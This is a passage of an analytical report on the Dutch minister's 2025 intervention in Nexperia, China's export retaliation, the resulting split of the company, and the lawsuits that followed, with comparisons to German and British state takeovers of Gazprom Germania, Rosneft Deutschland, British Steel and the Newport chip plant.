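China's stated reasons concerned the treatment of a Chinese owner. Xinhua's *China blasts Dutch interference in semiconductor manufacturer Nexperia* (2025) reports that on 16 October the commerce ministry's spokesperson, He Yongqian, objected to the Dutch "overstretching of the national security concept" and intervention in the company's internal affairs. In a later reply to Šefčovič, which Xinhua's *China welcomes EU's efforts on Nexperia issue* (2025) dates to 9 November, the ministry said the root cause of the disruption lay with the Dutch side and asked the EU to press the Dutch to revoke their measures. On this view, the Dutch had broken the supply chain and China was granting exemptions to repair it.

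The Dutch government wants states to use export controls as precisely as possible and for their traditional purpose of stopping the spread of weapons. Karremans said imposing them without clear security grounds was undesirable. Van der Lee, his sharpest critic, agreed with him that China's reaction was disproportionate.

The Dutch position is sound in principle. A diode for a car's headlights is not a plausible weapons risk, and MOFCOM's complaints about Dutch interference do not depend on there being such a risk. But Beijing could reply that the Dutch government had also stretched a security law, since Karremans used an act meant for emergencies to stop a chief executive from stripping a company of its assets. The better distinction is that the Dutch order bound only the Nexperia group and left production and exports alone, whereas the Chinese measure cut off hundreds of customers uninvolved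 in the dispute.

### What the ministry says it had assessed

Karremans told Kouwenhouven and colleagues that officials designed the order with several scenarios in mind, so it left normal production and exports alone. In December, the D66 MP Oualhadj asked Karremans whether he had assessed the risk that China would treat the order as nationalisation and restrict exports (Oualhadj and Karremans, 2025). He answered that the ministry had recognised the sensitivity in advance and therefore informed Beijing as soon as possible. The Dutch ambassador went to the Chinese commerce ministry to explain that the measure was aimed at one man's conduct and not at China.

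These precautions addressed the risks that the order itself would interrupt production and that Beijing would misunderstand it. They offered no protection if Beijing understood the order and retaliated anyway.

The published answers contain no estimate of what retaliation would cost. Verouden and colleagues asked what economic analysis the ministry had made before intervening, and Karremans described the dependence that would have followed if he had done nothing. They also asked whether he had anticipated disruption at the Chinese plants and how he had prepared for it. He wrote that officials had considered possible consequences, but that he could not say more because company information was involved. A good classified analysis may exist, but a government can describe its preparations in general terms without revealing company secrets, and Karremans did not mention any preparations.

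He said more about why he had thought a company-specific export measure unlikely. He told MPs that export controls are a tool against the making of weapons and that governments never use them against a single company. The second claim was plainly wrong, since the United States had put Wingtech on its Entity List less than a year before. China's export licensing had also already disrupted the car industry. In April 2025 China began to require licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and by June slow licensing had stopped some European suppliers' production lines.

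Karremans had reasoned from the tool's intended purpose. It would have been safer to start by asking where China could do the most damage while harming itself least.

In the debate, he had expressed doubt about what caused China's reaction, but two weeks later he wrote to Oualhadj that the order had led to a Chinese countermeasure, which had caused supply chain problems worldwide.

### A retaliation check for 29 September

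An official could have tested the plan in an afternoon, without telling anyone outside the ministry. The locations of Nexperia's factories were public. For each stage of production, the official would have asked who could stop it, what could replace it, and how long stocks would last.

| Stage | Country | Who could stop it | Substitute | Stock after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making wafers | Germany, United Kingdom | Nijmegen, Berlin or London | Chinese wafer factories, after testing | About nine weeks at the Chinese plant |
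| Packaging, about 70% | China | Beijing or the local managers | Malaysian and Philippine plants, after expansion | A few days to five weeks at customers |
| Packaging, about 30% | Malaysia, Philippines | Their governments, which had no evident motive | Each other, in part | As above |
| Building chips into car parts | Many countries | No single government | Other makers' chips, after testing | Varies by supplier |

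The stock figures in the table come from October and November, so in September the official would have had to estimate them. A rough estimate would have been enough. If customers held three weeks of chips and the Malaysian and Philippine plants kept delivering their 30 per cent, customers would draw down their stock at 70 per cent of the normal rate, and it would last 3 ÷ 0.7, or a little over four weeks.

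Even this is optimistic, because it treats all chips as interchangeable. If only Dongguan packages a particular transistor, the stock of that transistor lasts three weeks, and one missing part is enough to halt production of a car. One could therefore have forecast that the first production lines would stop three to four weeks after a Chinese export measure. Honda's plant in Mexico stopped after 24 days.

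The Chinese packaging plant was thus the link that would fail first. The other plants could have done little to help in time. A packaging plant cannot double its output at once, since it needs new machines and trained staff, and customers have to approve the parts. Even if the other plants had managed it, the same three weeks of stock would have lasted only seven and a half weeks.

In judging whether China would use this weakness, the Dutch government relied heavily on the mutual dependence between European wafer factories and Asian packaging plants. Karremans pointed out that Chinese carmakers use the same chips. China largely avoided harming them by restricting exports but not sales within China. In the debate, the BBB MP Vermeer argued that Chinese leaders might care about pride and their standing at home as well as money, so a relationship that looked economically balanced to the Dutch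 might not look balanced to them.

The check should also cover retaliation outside the chip industry. Karremans put Dutch trade with China at almost €100 billion a year. When MPs asked whether Chinese duties on pork were connected to Nexperia, he said he had no formal indication of this but could not rule it out. In December, de Volkskrant reported that a Chinese-language website in Hungary had published the names of six Dutch intelligence officers, apparently as part of the retaliation. Neither link is proven, and an official could hardly have predicted that the names would be published.

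From the check, the ministry would have learned that it had about three weeks to reach an arrangement with Beijing. It could have drafted one in secret, including terms for wafer payments and a list of the customers closest to running out of chips. The Minister may still have been right to act against Zhang, despite a few bad weeks for carmakers, because Europe stood to lose the wafer factories as well if the reports about Zhang were right.

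It might also have drawn attention to the finished chips already in Dongguan. Nexperia ships more than 100 billion products a year, and about 190 million chips a day passed through its Chinese packaging operations. The new management could in principle have flown out the finished chips between Zhang's suspension on 1 October and China's measure on 4 October. But China's National Day holiday began on 1 October, so few people would have been at work to pack the chips or clear them through customs. An order a week earlier would have left more time to ship them, though the ministry was then still checking its first reports.

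## Ending the order and living with the split

Karremans suspended the order on 19 November 2025, fifty days after issuing it. By then Nexperia's head office had lost control of its Chinese plants, and the suspension did not restore it.

### Why the Minister suspended the order

In his letter to parliament that day, Karremans wrote that he was suspending the order because the Chinese authorities seemed to be granting export permission to companies in Europe and elsewhere, and because his talks with them had convinced him that a suspension would help towards a long-term solution. He trusted that China would keep issuing licences to all companies in all countries, and that deliveries would follow. The Dutch government called China's steps "a show of goodwill" in its English statement. Neither text sets a number of licences or a date by which exports had to return to normal, so Karremans alone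 would judge whether China had done enough.

The court's measures made the suspension fairly safe. The order had given the ministry a veto over harmful decisions, which mattered most while Zhang was making them. By November, Dierick had the casting vote on both boards and Croiset van Uchelen voted the shares, so Zhang's allies could no longer push a transfer through. Karremans wrote that these measures gave him confidence for as long as they lasted. If the judges had returned Wingtech's votes in February 2026, he could have revived the order at once.

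The minister gave up his veto over the new management. Nexperia now only had to inform him when it moved production equipment or knowledge between its own sites. The Dutch companies could report only what they knew, and the Chinese plants now shared little information with them. As worded in the letter, the duty to inform also doesn't cover knowledge passed to outside manufacturers. Nexperia made agreements with two such manufacturers in 2026, and the ministry could probably have blocked those agreements under the original order.

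The suspension did not give Wingtech back full control of Nexperia. Wingtech said the ruling of 7 October still prevented that, according to Zheng's *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order* (2025). Some journalists took the suspension to mean that Wingtech had its company back, and Dow Jones had to correct Calatayud and Kirby's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (2025), which had implied this.

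According to Just Auto, Wingtech also challenged the government's intervention, separately from its Supreme Court appeal. The outcome of that challenge is not known, and even a win against the Minister would not have restored Wingtech's votes.

### The one-year limit

The order was to last at most a year, so its term should have ended on 30 September 2026. No known public statement settles what happened then. The order may have expired, which would also have ended the duty to report transfers. Or the ministry may have extended or replaced it. The Act sets no maximum term, and a minister can deliver an order to one company without publishing it. Someone could also argue that the suspension had paused the order's term, although a fixed time limit would normally keep running.

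The diplomacy of 2026 makes a renewal look unlikely. Wang (2026), in *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*, reports that China's commerce ministry said in July that the two governments had agreed to create a favourable environment for the companies to settle the dispute themselves. The ministry also said both sides had agreed that administrative intervention should end, a claim Global Times repeated in November. A new order would have contradicted that, but the first order stayed secret for twelve days, and a second could stay secret too.

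If the order has expired, the State has no direct power over Nexperia under the Act. Protection of the European factories then depends on the Enterprise Chamber's measures, which the judges can lift without asking the Minister.

### How one company became two

Nexperia dates the split to 1 October 2025, the day the court first suspended Zhang. When a parent company loses control of a subsidiary, it must remove the subsidiary's sales and assets from its accounts, even if it still owns every share. Nexperia did this with five Chinese companies, including the owners of the Dongguan and Wuxi plants and a unit of ITEC, the group's maker of chip production equipment. The Chinese managers broke away over several weeks, so Nexperia probably chose the date partly for convenience, as it was the first day of a quarter.

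Evertiq puts the resulting one-off losses for 2025 at $1.18 billion. Of this, $448 million is a write-down of goodwill, the part of an earlier purchase price that exceeded the value of the identifiable assets. Another $308 million comes from removing the five companies, and the remaining $424 million or so is other write-downs and exceptional items. Much of the loss is on paper. Before these items, Nexperia earned about $414 million from its operations and took in $444 million in cash.

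Both sides then made the separation harder to undo. After the head office in Nijmegen stopped sending them wafers in October 2025, the Chinese plants turned to Chinese suppliers. In March 2026 the plants' employees lost access to their accounts on the group's computer systems. By the end of August the Chinese business had its own software to manage orders, inventory and accounting, with direct data links to its main customers, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). The head office could no longer see the Chinese subsidiaries' financial records. Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reports that the head office gave Wingtech's auditor extensive information for Wingtech's 2025 accounts but got no substantive answer to its own questions about the Chinese units' finances.

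Zhang Qiuming, the chief executive of the Chinese business (not the suspended Zhang Xuezheng), presented its results in Shanghai in August 2026. China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026) reports more than 40 billion chips delivered in eleven months and production that is now almost entirely Chinese. The 12-inch wafers that the unit had tried in small batches in March were in mass production. The group's European factories have no 12-inch lines. The unit also said it had had no quality incidents, which outsiders cannot check and which seems inconsistent with Nijmegen's warning to customers about the unit's chips.

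Nijmegen had the opposite problem, with enough wafers but too few places to package them. It added machines in Malaysia and the Philippines, and 7,000 square metres of production space in Malaysia. It also announced a collaboration with Polar Semiconductor, an American contract wafer manufacturer. In September 2026 it signed a partnership with Tata Electronics, part of the Indian Tata group, that covers making wafers as well as packaging and testing chips. Tata is to make Nexperia's power-control chips in Gujarat and package them in Assam, so the partnership begins a second complete supply chain outside China. A new plant has to pass customers' tests before it can supply carmakers, so the partnership probably did little for deliveries in 2026.

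The European sales figures below come from Evertiq's *Nexperia redovisar starkt första kvartal*, *Nexperia reports 18% revenue growth in Q2* and *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (all 2026). The last also gives the packaging capacity.

| | Whole company before the split | Nijmegen's side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | About $515 million on average in 2024 | $300 million, $356 million and $389 million in the first three quarters of 2026 | Unclear |
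| Chips | More than 100 billion shipped a year | Capacity to package about 55 billion a year by October 2026 | More than 40 billion delivered in eleven months |
| Source of wafers | Mainly Hamburg and Manchester | Hamburg and Manchester, with Polar and Tata as partners | Almost entirely Chinese |

By the third quarter of 2026, the Nijmegen side of the company was earning about 75 per cent of what the whole company had earned in an average quarter of 2024. The annual total for 2025, $2.04 billion, was almost the same as in 2024, but it included nine months of the Chinese units. The Malaysian and Philippine plants used to package about 30 per cent of the group's chips, or roughly 30 billion a year, so if they were running near full capacity then, their capacity has since grown by about 80 per cent.

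The Chinese plants have delivered about three fifths as many chips as they packaged in a comparable period before the split. Yicai's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) gives Wingtech's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as 2.1 billion yuan, about $315 million. It is unclear whether that includes the Chinese plants. If it does, they earned less than one cent per chip, about half of Nexperia's old average. If it doesn't, their sales are missing from both Wingtech's and Nexperia's accounts.

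Wingtech has suffered more than either half of Nexperia. It lost 623 million yuan in those nine months, after a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier, and its shares had fallen by more than 70 per cent in 2026 by mid-November. Yicai blames the dispute for a 93 per cent fall in Wingtech's revenue, but it can explain only part of the fall. Revenue fell by about 28 billion yuan, roughly twice Nexperia's annual sales of about 14 billion. Wingtech had also sold most of its phone-making business to Luxshare, another Chinese electronics manufacturer.

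### The lawsuits

The two sides are now fighting over money, patents and witnesses in at least four courts besides the Enterprise Chamber and the Supreme Court.

| Court | Claimant | Sum | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dongguan Intermediate People's Court | Wingtech and Yuching | 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) | Court accepted the case in May 2026; no trial by September |
| Same court, freezing order in that case | Wingtech and Yuching | 2.14 billion yuan (about $315 million) | In force from August 2026 to about August 2029 |
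| Same court, ban on selling shares and patents | Wingtech's side | None | In force since 2 November 2026 |
| Amsterdam court | Nexperia | $2 billion plus interest | Wingtech said on 4 November 2026 that it had received no summons |
| Court of The Hague | Nexperia | None | Injunction granted on 2 November 2026 |
| Arnhem court | Wingtech's side | None | Limited questioning of directors allowed in September 2026 |
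| Investment-treaty tribunal | Wingtech, if it brings a claim | Unknown | No confirmed claim |

In Dongguan, Wingtech is suing Nexperia Holding, Nexperia B.V., ITEC and three individuals. It accuses them of carrying out, or helping to carry out, "discriminatory restrictive measures" imposed by the Dutch side. The phrase comes from China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which lets Chinese companies sue those who apply such measures against them. Nexperia's managers are therefore being sued in China partly for doing what a Dutch court put them in place to do. Wingtech is seeking money and the restoration of its control.

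The freeze covers just over a quarter of the sum Wingtech claims. It includes Nexperia's shares in four Chinese subsidiaries and ITEC's share in a fifth, and China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports that the freeze will last about three years. Nexperia (2026) replied that Chinese courts often grant such orders easily, without judging the claim, and that the frozen companies play no part in its current operations. Both points seem fair, but Nexperia can no longer sell the five companies or offer them in a settlement without the Dongguan court's consent. If Wingtech wins, it could take them as part of its damages, which would make the split permanent in law as well.

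Nexperia has its own $2 billion claim against Wingtech, Zhang Xuezheng and two of the Chinese Nexperia companies. It accuses them of breaking agreements within the group and building a separate, competing supply chain. The sum is close to Nexperia's annual revenue before the split and larger than the one-off losses in its accounts. Wingtech disputes the allegations and the calculation. To win damages, Nexperia will have to separate the harm done by the breakaway from that done by China's export measure and Nexperia's own wafer stop, which will be difficult because all three happened in the same month.

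Evertiq reports that in another case, over patents, the Court of The Hague granted an injunction barring Nexperia (China) Ltd. from using a Chinese judgment anywhere in the EU. The judgment limits Nexperia's power to enforce its patents and trademarks. Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia-eigenaar mag bestuurders onder ede verhoren* (2026) reports that in Arnhem, Wingtech's side won the right to question Nexperia's directors under oath, but only about the repayment of a loan. Nexperia had feared a much broader search for evidence.

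None of these cases makes the Dutch State pay for the order. The Act's compensation rule is meant for the holders of the goods, so it probably would not help Wingtech. An investment treaty might, because it lets a foreign investor bring a State before international arbitrators. The Netherlands has such treaties with China and with Hong Kong, where Yuching is registered. Arbitrators would probably look at the State's conduct as a whole, including the court's measures, because a State is responsible for its courts under international law. That would help Wingtech, whose main loss came from the court's measures rather than the order.

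### The measures of 11 November 2026

While the lawsuits multiplied, the court-appointed officials sought a way out of the deadlock. They had proposed a "Two Circles" structure, according to a Wingtech stock exchange filing described by Evertiq. Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies, and outside investors would take control of the rest of Nexperia, leaving Wingtech with a minority stake in it. In the ministry's original talks, Wingtech was to sell only a minority stake. Wingtech rejected the "Two Circles" proposal as expropriation.

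The officials answered that Wingtech had misrepresented confidential discussions. They denied that they were currently preparing to sell a majority stake or seeking to divide the company, but they did not mention Two Circles by name, and their denial does not rule out an earlier proposal. They also argued that returning control to Wingtech would endanger the company because of export controls in several major countries. One such control was the American affiliates rule, which Washington had suspended for only a year and which would not apply to Nexperia if Wingtech's stake fell below half.

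Wingtech had meanwhile asked the court in Dongguan to have the Enterprise Chamber's investigation called off or, failing that, to give it all the shares in Nexperia B.V. free of charge. On 2 November the court barred six defendants from selling, transferring or diluting shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries, and from disposing of certain patents and other assets.

Nine days later the Enterprise Chamber answered with new immediate measures against Wingtech, Yuching, the Chinese Nexperia business, Zhang and individual leaders of Wingtech. By Nexperia's account, the judges found that Wingtech's actions undermined their earlier rulings, were meant to weaken the officials and amounted to an "abuse of law". By Wingtech's account, the ruling requires it to:

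- withdraw both of those Dongguan claims within seven days;
- refrain from using the Dongguan ruling of 2 November to stop sales of patents or assets, or to block a long-term solution;
- stop obstructing Nexperia's financing, licensing, expansion and partnerships, including those with Tata and Polar;
- let the officials approach investors, and not talk to those investors itself without their written consent.

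The judges rejected Nexperia's remaining requests. The day after the ruling, the officials said they would find out who might want a majority or minority stake, as Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen* (2026) reports.

Most of the obligations carry a penalty of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €100 million for each obligation and €300 million overall. A party that ignored one obligation would reach its limit in twenty days. The overall limit is slightly more than Wingtech's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which makes it a serious threat to a company already losing money. However, Wingtech would face no additional penalties for further violations after reaching the overall limit.

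Wingtech plans to appeal, but the ruling applies in the meantime. The company calls the measures a cross-border anti-suit injunction, a court order meant to stop a lawsuit in another country. According to Global Times, Wingtech told investors that Chinese courts cannot recognise or enforce the ruling, and that anyone who helps violate the Dongguan court's orders may be liable under Chinese law.

Wingtech is probably right that no Chinese court will collect the penalties, but Nexperia could still collect them in the Netherlands. Dutch law gives such penalties to the party that won the order, here Nexperia, and lets it seize the debtor's Dutch assets if the debtor doesn't pay. Yuching's most valuable Dutch asset is its stake in Nexperia Holding, so Wingtech could lose part of the company by defying the ruling.

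The Dongguan ban has a similar limit. It cannot stop a Dutch notary from transferring shares in a Dutch company, but it may deter buyers. The officials have permission to look for investors, but Wingtech has made investing riskier for any carmaker or investment fund with business in China, which would have to consider whether buying into Nexperia could lead to a lawsuit there.

### Whether the intervention achieved its aims

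Karremans wanted to keep chip production and the knowledge behind it in Europe, and to secure the supply of chips to European industry. He has succeeded most clearly on production. The factories in Hamburg and Manchester still make wafers under Nijmegen's control, and the business outside China is profitable and growing. In his November letter he wrote that without the order these factories would soon have gone. That may be right, but the public still has only his word that there were plans to close them.

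The intervention kept Nexperia's know-how in Europe but did not keep it from a competitor. Nexperia B.V. still owns the patents, and a Dutch court is protecting them in the EU. But the Chinese unit announced its own bipolar transistors on 12-inch wafers about five months after the Nijmegen headquarters cut off its supply, which is hardly long enough to learn to make them from nothing. Chinese engineers may have built up some of that expertise legitimately over years in the group, or it may have come from Zhang's wafer company in Shanghai.

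After the shortage of late 2025, Nexperia's customers had to wait until about July 2026 before deliveries clearly improved, according to *Nexperia fährt Chip-Produktion wieder hoch* (2026). They are now less exposed to a single plant in Dongguan. This falls somewhat short of the security Karremans had in mind, because he had wanted to preserve the mutual dependence between Europe and Asia, and the Chinese plants, by their own account, now hardly need European wafers.

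Someone defending the intervention could answer that Europe kept the half that is harder to replace. Nexperia greatly enlarged its packaging capacity within a year, whereas building a new wafer factory and getting carmakers to approve it usually takes several years. The dependence on Dongguan was also dangerous before the intervention, since Beijing could have stopped exports in any other dispute. On this view, the order and the court's measures exposed a weakness that Europe would have had to deal with eventually, and exposed it while Europe still had factories to build on.

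Critics point to the order of events. In September 2025 Nexperia was whole and supplying its customers with chips. Within a month it had split, and it now faces a rival that knows its products and customers and uses larger, cheaper wafers. The Enterprise Chamber said in February 2026 that the divisions had emerged after its own earlier measures and had severely disrupted production, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*. Karremans had intervened to stop people from building a separate business in China at the expense of the European one. In its $2 billion claim, Nexperia accuses Wingtech of doing almost exactly that since October 2025.

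Karremans can't attribute the whole outcome to the court, because the State had asked it to act and he has acknowledged that his order led to China's export measure. He can fairly say, though, that the Chinese managers rejected the new leadership the court had installed and that his order didn't interfere with production.

The critics also assume that Nexperia would otherwise have stayed one company. If the reports that reached the ministry were accurate, Zhang was already separating the Chinese business from the European one, and he would have taken the patents and the money with him. Europe would have lost more, though more slowly and perhaps without a sudden shortage. I find this account more plausible because the wafer orders and the dismissals fit it, but the court's published findings do not establish a plan to close Hamburg.

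The investigators' report could change that judgement. If they find such a plan, the split looks like damage that had to be accepted to save the factories. If they find only that Zhang ordered about $120 million worth of wafers beyond what Nexperia needed, the intervention looks much worse, because the company has since written off almost ten times that amount and the court could have cancelled the orders without the Minister's help.

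## Other European powers to take control of a company quickly

Karremans could block changes at Nexperia, but only a court could remove its chief executive and take away its owner's votes. A German minister can do both with one order, as the German government did in 2022 at the subsidiaries of the Russian energy companies Gazprom and Rosneft. In April 2025 the British Parliament gave ministers even wider powers over a Chinese-owned steelworks. Britain had earlier used a slower method, a forced sale, on Nexperia itself.

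### Gazprom Germania

Gazprom Germania managed the Russian gas company's businesses in Germany and other European countries, including gas trading, pipelines and storage sites. In the spring of 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, two little-known Russian companies, GPEBS and Palmary, acquired it indirectly. On 1 April GPEBS resolved to liquidate Gazprom Germania and told its managers to carry this out, according to the law firm Raue's *GAZPROM Germania under state control and now?*

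The German economics ministry, then known as BMWK, stepped in three days later. A buyer from outside the EU needs the ministry's approval to acquire critical infrastructure, and the ministry had not approved this purchase. BMWK (2022) called the acquisition provisionally invalid, which meant the liquidation was unlawful too. The ministry transferred all voting rights in the company to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of energy networks, until 30 September. As trustee, the regulator could dismiss and appoint managers and give them instructions, and nobody could dispose of the company's assets without its approval.

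Germany's first order had a doubtful legal basis. The ministry issued it against a single company under the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, and one objection was that this law required a general regulation for a trusteeship. Parliament then provided a better basis by adding a trusteeship power to the Energy Security of Supply Act. On 17 June, about ten weeks after the first order, the ministry replaced it with one under that law, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of SEFE Securing Energy for Europe GmbH*. Karremans, by contrast, relied on the 1952 Act throughout.

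Russia retaliated with sanctions on the company and almost all its subsidiaries. Banks and trading partners also pulled out because they could not tell who owned it. The German State kept the company running with loans of up to €13.8 billion and took it over in November. According to BMWK (2022), the ministry reduced the share capital to zero, which removed the old shareholder, and the State paid in €225.6 million as the new owner. The old shareholder's compensation depended on the market value of its shares, which was probably low because the company had more debts than assets. Nobody sued before the deadline.

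The trusteeship was meant to last six months but ended in nationalisation after seven. By then the ministry had little choice, because the company could not survive without public money and supplied many municipal utilities through a subsidiary with about 20 per cent of the market.

### Rosneft Deutschland

The Rosneft case is closer to Nexperia's. Rosneft Deutschland and a sister company held stakes in three German refineries. The most important was the PCK refinery in Schwedt, which was designed for Russian crude oil and supplies north-eastern Germany and Berlin's airport.

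Like Nexperia, Rosneft Deutschland had gone to the ministry for help. In March 2022 it reported that business partners were refusing to deal with it even where sanctions allowed them to, and that it might become insolvent. The ministry wrote a "letter of comfort" explaining that EU sanctions did not cover the German subsidiaries. When the company later asked for another letter, the ministry declined and began to consider a trusteeship. Rosneft Deutschland warned of Russian countermeasures. Soon after, the ministry received reports of attempts to withdraw capital from the German companies, and it issued the trusteeship order without first hearing their owners.

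The order, BMWK's *Anordnung gemäß § 17 des Energiesicherungsgesetzes* (2022), is dated 14 September and appeared in the federal gazette two days later. For six months, it gave the Bundesnetzagentur much the same powers as it had at Gazprom Germania.

The parent companies of Rosneft's German subsidiaries sued over the trusteeship order. Germany's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) heard evidence over several days and dismissed their claims on 14 March 2023, the day before the order would have expired. Its press release, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über deutsche Rosneft-Töchter ist rechtmäßig* (2023), addresses several points that no court has settled for the Dutch order.

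The judges held that the ministry could skip the hearing because reports of capital withdrawals made the matter urgent. The law requires a concrete danger, but the judges did not require proof that the PCK refinery would fail. They accepted a fairly low probability because fuel supply matters so much. A shutdown might have left homes without heating and ambulances without fuel. The judges also found that milder conditions would not have been enough, because they would not have reassured the banks and insurers of a Russian-controlled company.

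The court held that the State owed no compensation because Rosneft kept its shares and the trustee could not sell them. The trustee could sell the companies' assets only to preserve their value. For similar reasons, the court held that a six-month trusteeship was not equivalent to expropriation under the investment treaty between Germany and the Soviet Union. Rosneft also argued that the real purpose was to impose an oil embargo without a legal basis. The judges rejected this after examining the ministry's files, which showed that officials had discussed a trusteeship more than two months before the EU adopted the relevant sanctions. Karremans faces a similar suspicion about American influence, but no court has examined his files.

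Part of this reasoning depends on the six-month term, but the trusteeship is now more than four years old. According to the case data in the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über inländische Tochterunternehmen des Rosneft-Konzerns* (2023), a chamber of the Federal Constitutional Court issued a later decision in the matter in November 2024. The trusteeship continued, and the ministry renewed it every six months until February 2026, when it switched to a new law without a fixed end date.

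The United States strongly influenced the change. In October 2025 it imposed sanctions on Rosneft and exempted the company's German subsidiaries only until April 2026. *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft's German assets from US sanctions* (Kędzierski, 2026) cites media reports that the Americans had promised a lasting exemption if Germany made its control of the subsidiaries open-ended. The German parliament passed the law within a month, and the United States granted the exemption a week after the new order.

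The law requires the ministry to check every six months whether the conditions still apply (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen gegen restriktive Maßnahmen*, 2026). A lawsuit does not suspend the order. The owner can claim compensation only after the trusteeship ends, and only if the constitution's property guarantee protects that owner and the burden exceeds what the constitution expects property owners to bear. A company controlled by a foreign state could have difficulty showing that the guarantee protects it.

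Rosneft Deutschland (2026) says the trustee's powers are unchanged. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH*, the order can last as long as EU sanctions prohibit dealings with the companies and a further condition is met, such as a risk to essential supplies. *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026) reports that Rosneft's court challenge to the open-ended order is on hold. Kędzierski writes that the German government would prefer Rosneft to sell voluntarily, because nationalisation could bring retaliation and claims for compensation.

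### British Steel

British Steel's plant in Scunthorpe has the last blast furnaces in the United Kingdom that make steel from raw materials. Jingye, a Chinese company, bought British Steel in 2020 and said in 2025 that it was considering closing the furnaces. A blast furnace can be ruined if it cools in an uncontrolled way, so the government had to keep the furnaces supplied with coke and iron ore while it argued with Jingye.

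Ministers had no law that let them do this, so they asked Parliament for one. The House of Commons met on Saturday 12 April 2025 and received the bill (Hansard, 2025). It became law the same day, according to the explanatory notes to the Department for Business and Trade's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025). The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* notes that Parliament had last been recalled on a Saturday in 1982, during the Falklands War. It criticises the limited scrutiny of the bill and says Parliament did not change the text.

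The UK's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* sets a low threshold for government intervention. The minister may act if equipment at a steelworks in England seems to be at risk of going out of use and the minister considers its continued use to be in the public interest. The Act does not require a war, an emergency or any wrongdoing by the owner.

The minister can then order the company to keep the equipment running, sign contracts, appoint officers, make payments or stay out of insolvency proceedings. If the company disobeys, or there is a risk that it will, the minister may do anything the company could do to keep the equipment in safe use. Officials may enter by force, hire staff and run the plant, and the law treats their acts as the company's own. The State can recover its costs from the company or from others in its group. Disobedience can lead to two years in prison.

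The British law goes much further than the Goods Availability Act, under which a minister cannot order production. But it covers only steelmakers, so ministers could not have used it if Nexperia had tried to shut its factory in Manchester.

The Act's only provision on compensation allows the minister to set up a scheme. The government was preparing one in May 2025, according to Hansard's *British Steel* (2025). Jingye remained the owner for fifteen months while the State ran its plant. Parliament then passed the *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026*, dated 15 July, and ministers immediately used it to take ownership. They made the transfer outside working hours, before showing Parliament the regulations that brought it about. The junior minister Blair McDougall apologised to the Commons for this, citing commercial and diplomatic sensitivities, according to Westminster Brief's *British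 Steel*.

An independent valuer will decide whether Jingye receives any compensation, under rules the government expected to introduce in autumn 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *UK government nationalizes British Steel to safeguard domestic steelmaking*. Jingye complained that Britain was offering "almost zero compensation" and opened negotiations under investment treaties, which can lead to arbitration, according to ABC News' *Chinese company demands compensation from the UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026). Arnoldi's *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (2026) reports that in late August Jingye was still demanding payment for all its losses. No court is known to have ruled on either steel law.

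China's foreign ministry warned that the case would affect how Chinese investors saw Britain. This was milder than its reaction to the Dutch intervention, perhaps because China had less leverage. Scunthorpe does not send its steel to China for finishing, so Beijing could not stop British deliveries by closing a Chinese plant.

### Nexperia's factory in Newport

The British government took much longer over Newport, a Welsh chip factory. Nexperia already had a minority stake when it bought the rest in July 2021. The business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, saw no security problem. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, ordered a review anyway, which reached the same conclusion in April 2022 on the grounds that the technology was twenty years old and China already had it.

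In May 2022 ministers opened another investigation, under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The Act lets them review purchases of companies and impose conditions or order a sale, and it applies retroactively to deals completed since November 2020. After almost six months, on 16 November 2022, ministers ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of the factory, the share it had bought the year before. They were worried less about the chips the factory was making than about more advanced ones it might make later, and about access to expertise at neighbouring companies.

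Nexperia objected that it had offered not to make those chips, and hired lawyers to seek judicial review. No judgment on the order is known. In November 2023 Nexperia agreed to sell the whole factory to Vishay, an American chipmaker, for $177 million, and ministers approved the sale in March 2024. The State paid no compensation, because Vishay paid Nexperia for the factory. But being ordered to sell weakens a seller's bargaining position, and Nexperia bore any resulting loss.

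Like the Vifo Act, the British Act does not reach back far enough to undo Wingtech's purchase of Nexperia itself in 2019.

### Speed, control and legal safety

| | Trigger | Legal basis | Decision to effect | What the State could do | Compensation from the State | In court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nexperia order, 2025** | Reports of assets moving abroad | Emergency law of 1952 | 5 days from decision in principle | Veto changes | Owed to holders for losses; no known payment | No known ruling |
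| **Gazprom Germania, 2022** | Unapproved purchase and liquidation | Foreign trade law, then energy security law | Same day | Vote the shares, replace and instruct managers; later take ownership | Market value of the cancelled shares | Nobody sued over the change of ownership |
| **Rosneft Deutschland, 2022** | Refusals by business partners, reports of capital leaving | Energy security law; new sanctions law since 2026 | 2 days | Vote the shares, replace and instruct managers | None for the first six months | Upheld in 2023; new case on hold |
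| **British Steel, 2025** | Risk of furnaces closing | New law for steelmakers | Bill to law in one day | Order production, run the plant; take ownership under a 2026 law | Optional scheme; valuer to decide on ownership | No known ruling; treaty talks |
| **Newport, 2022** | Purchase in 2021 | Investment screening law | Almost 16 months from order to completed sale | Force a sale | None | No known ruling |

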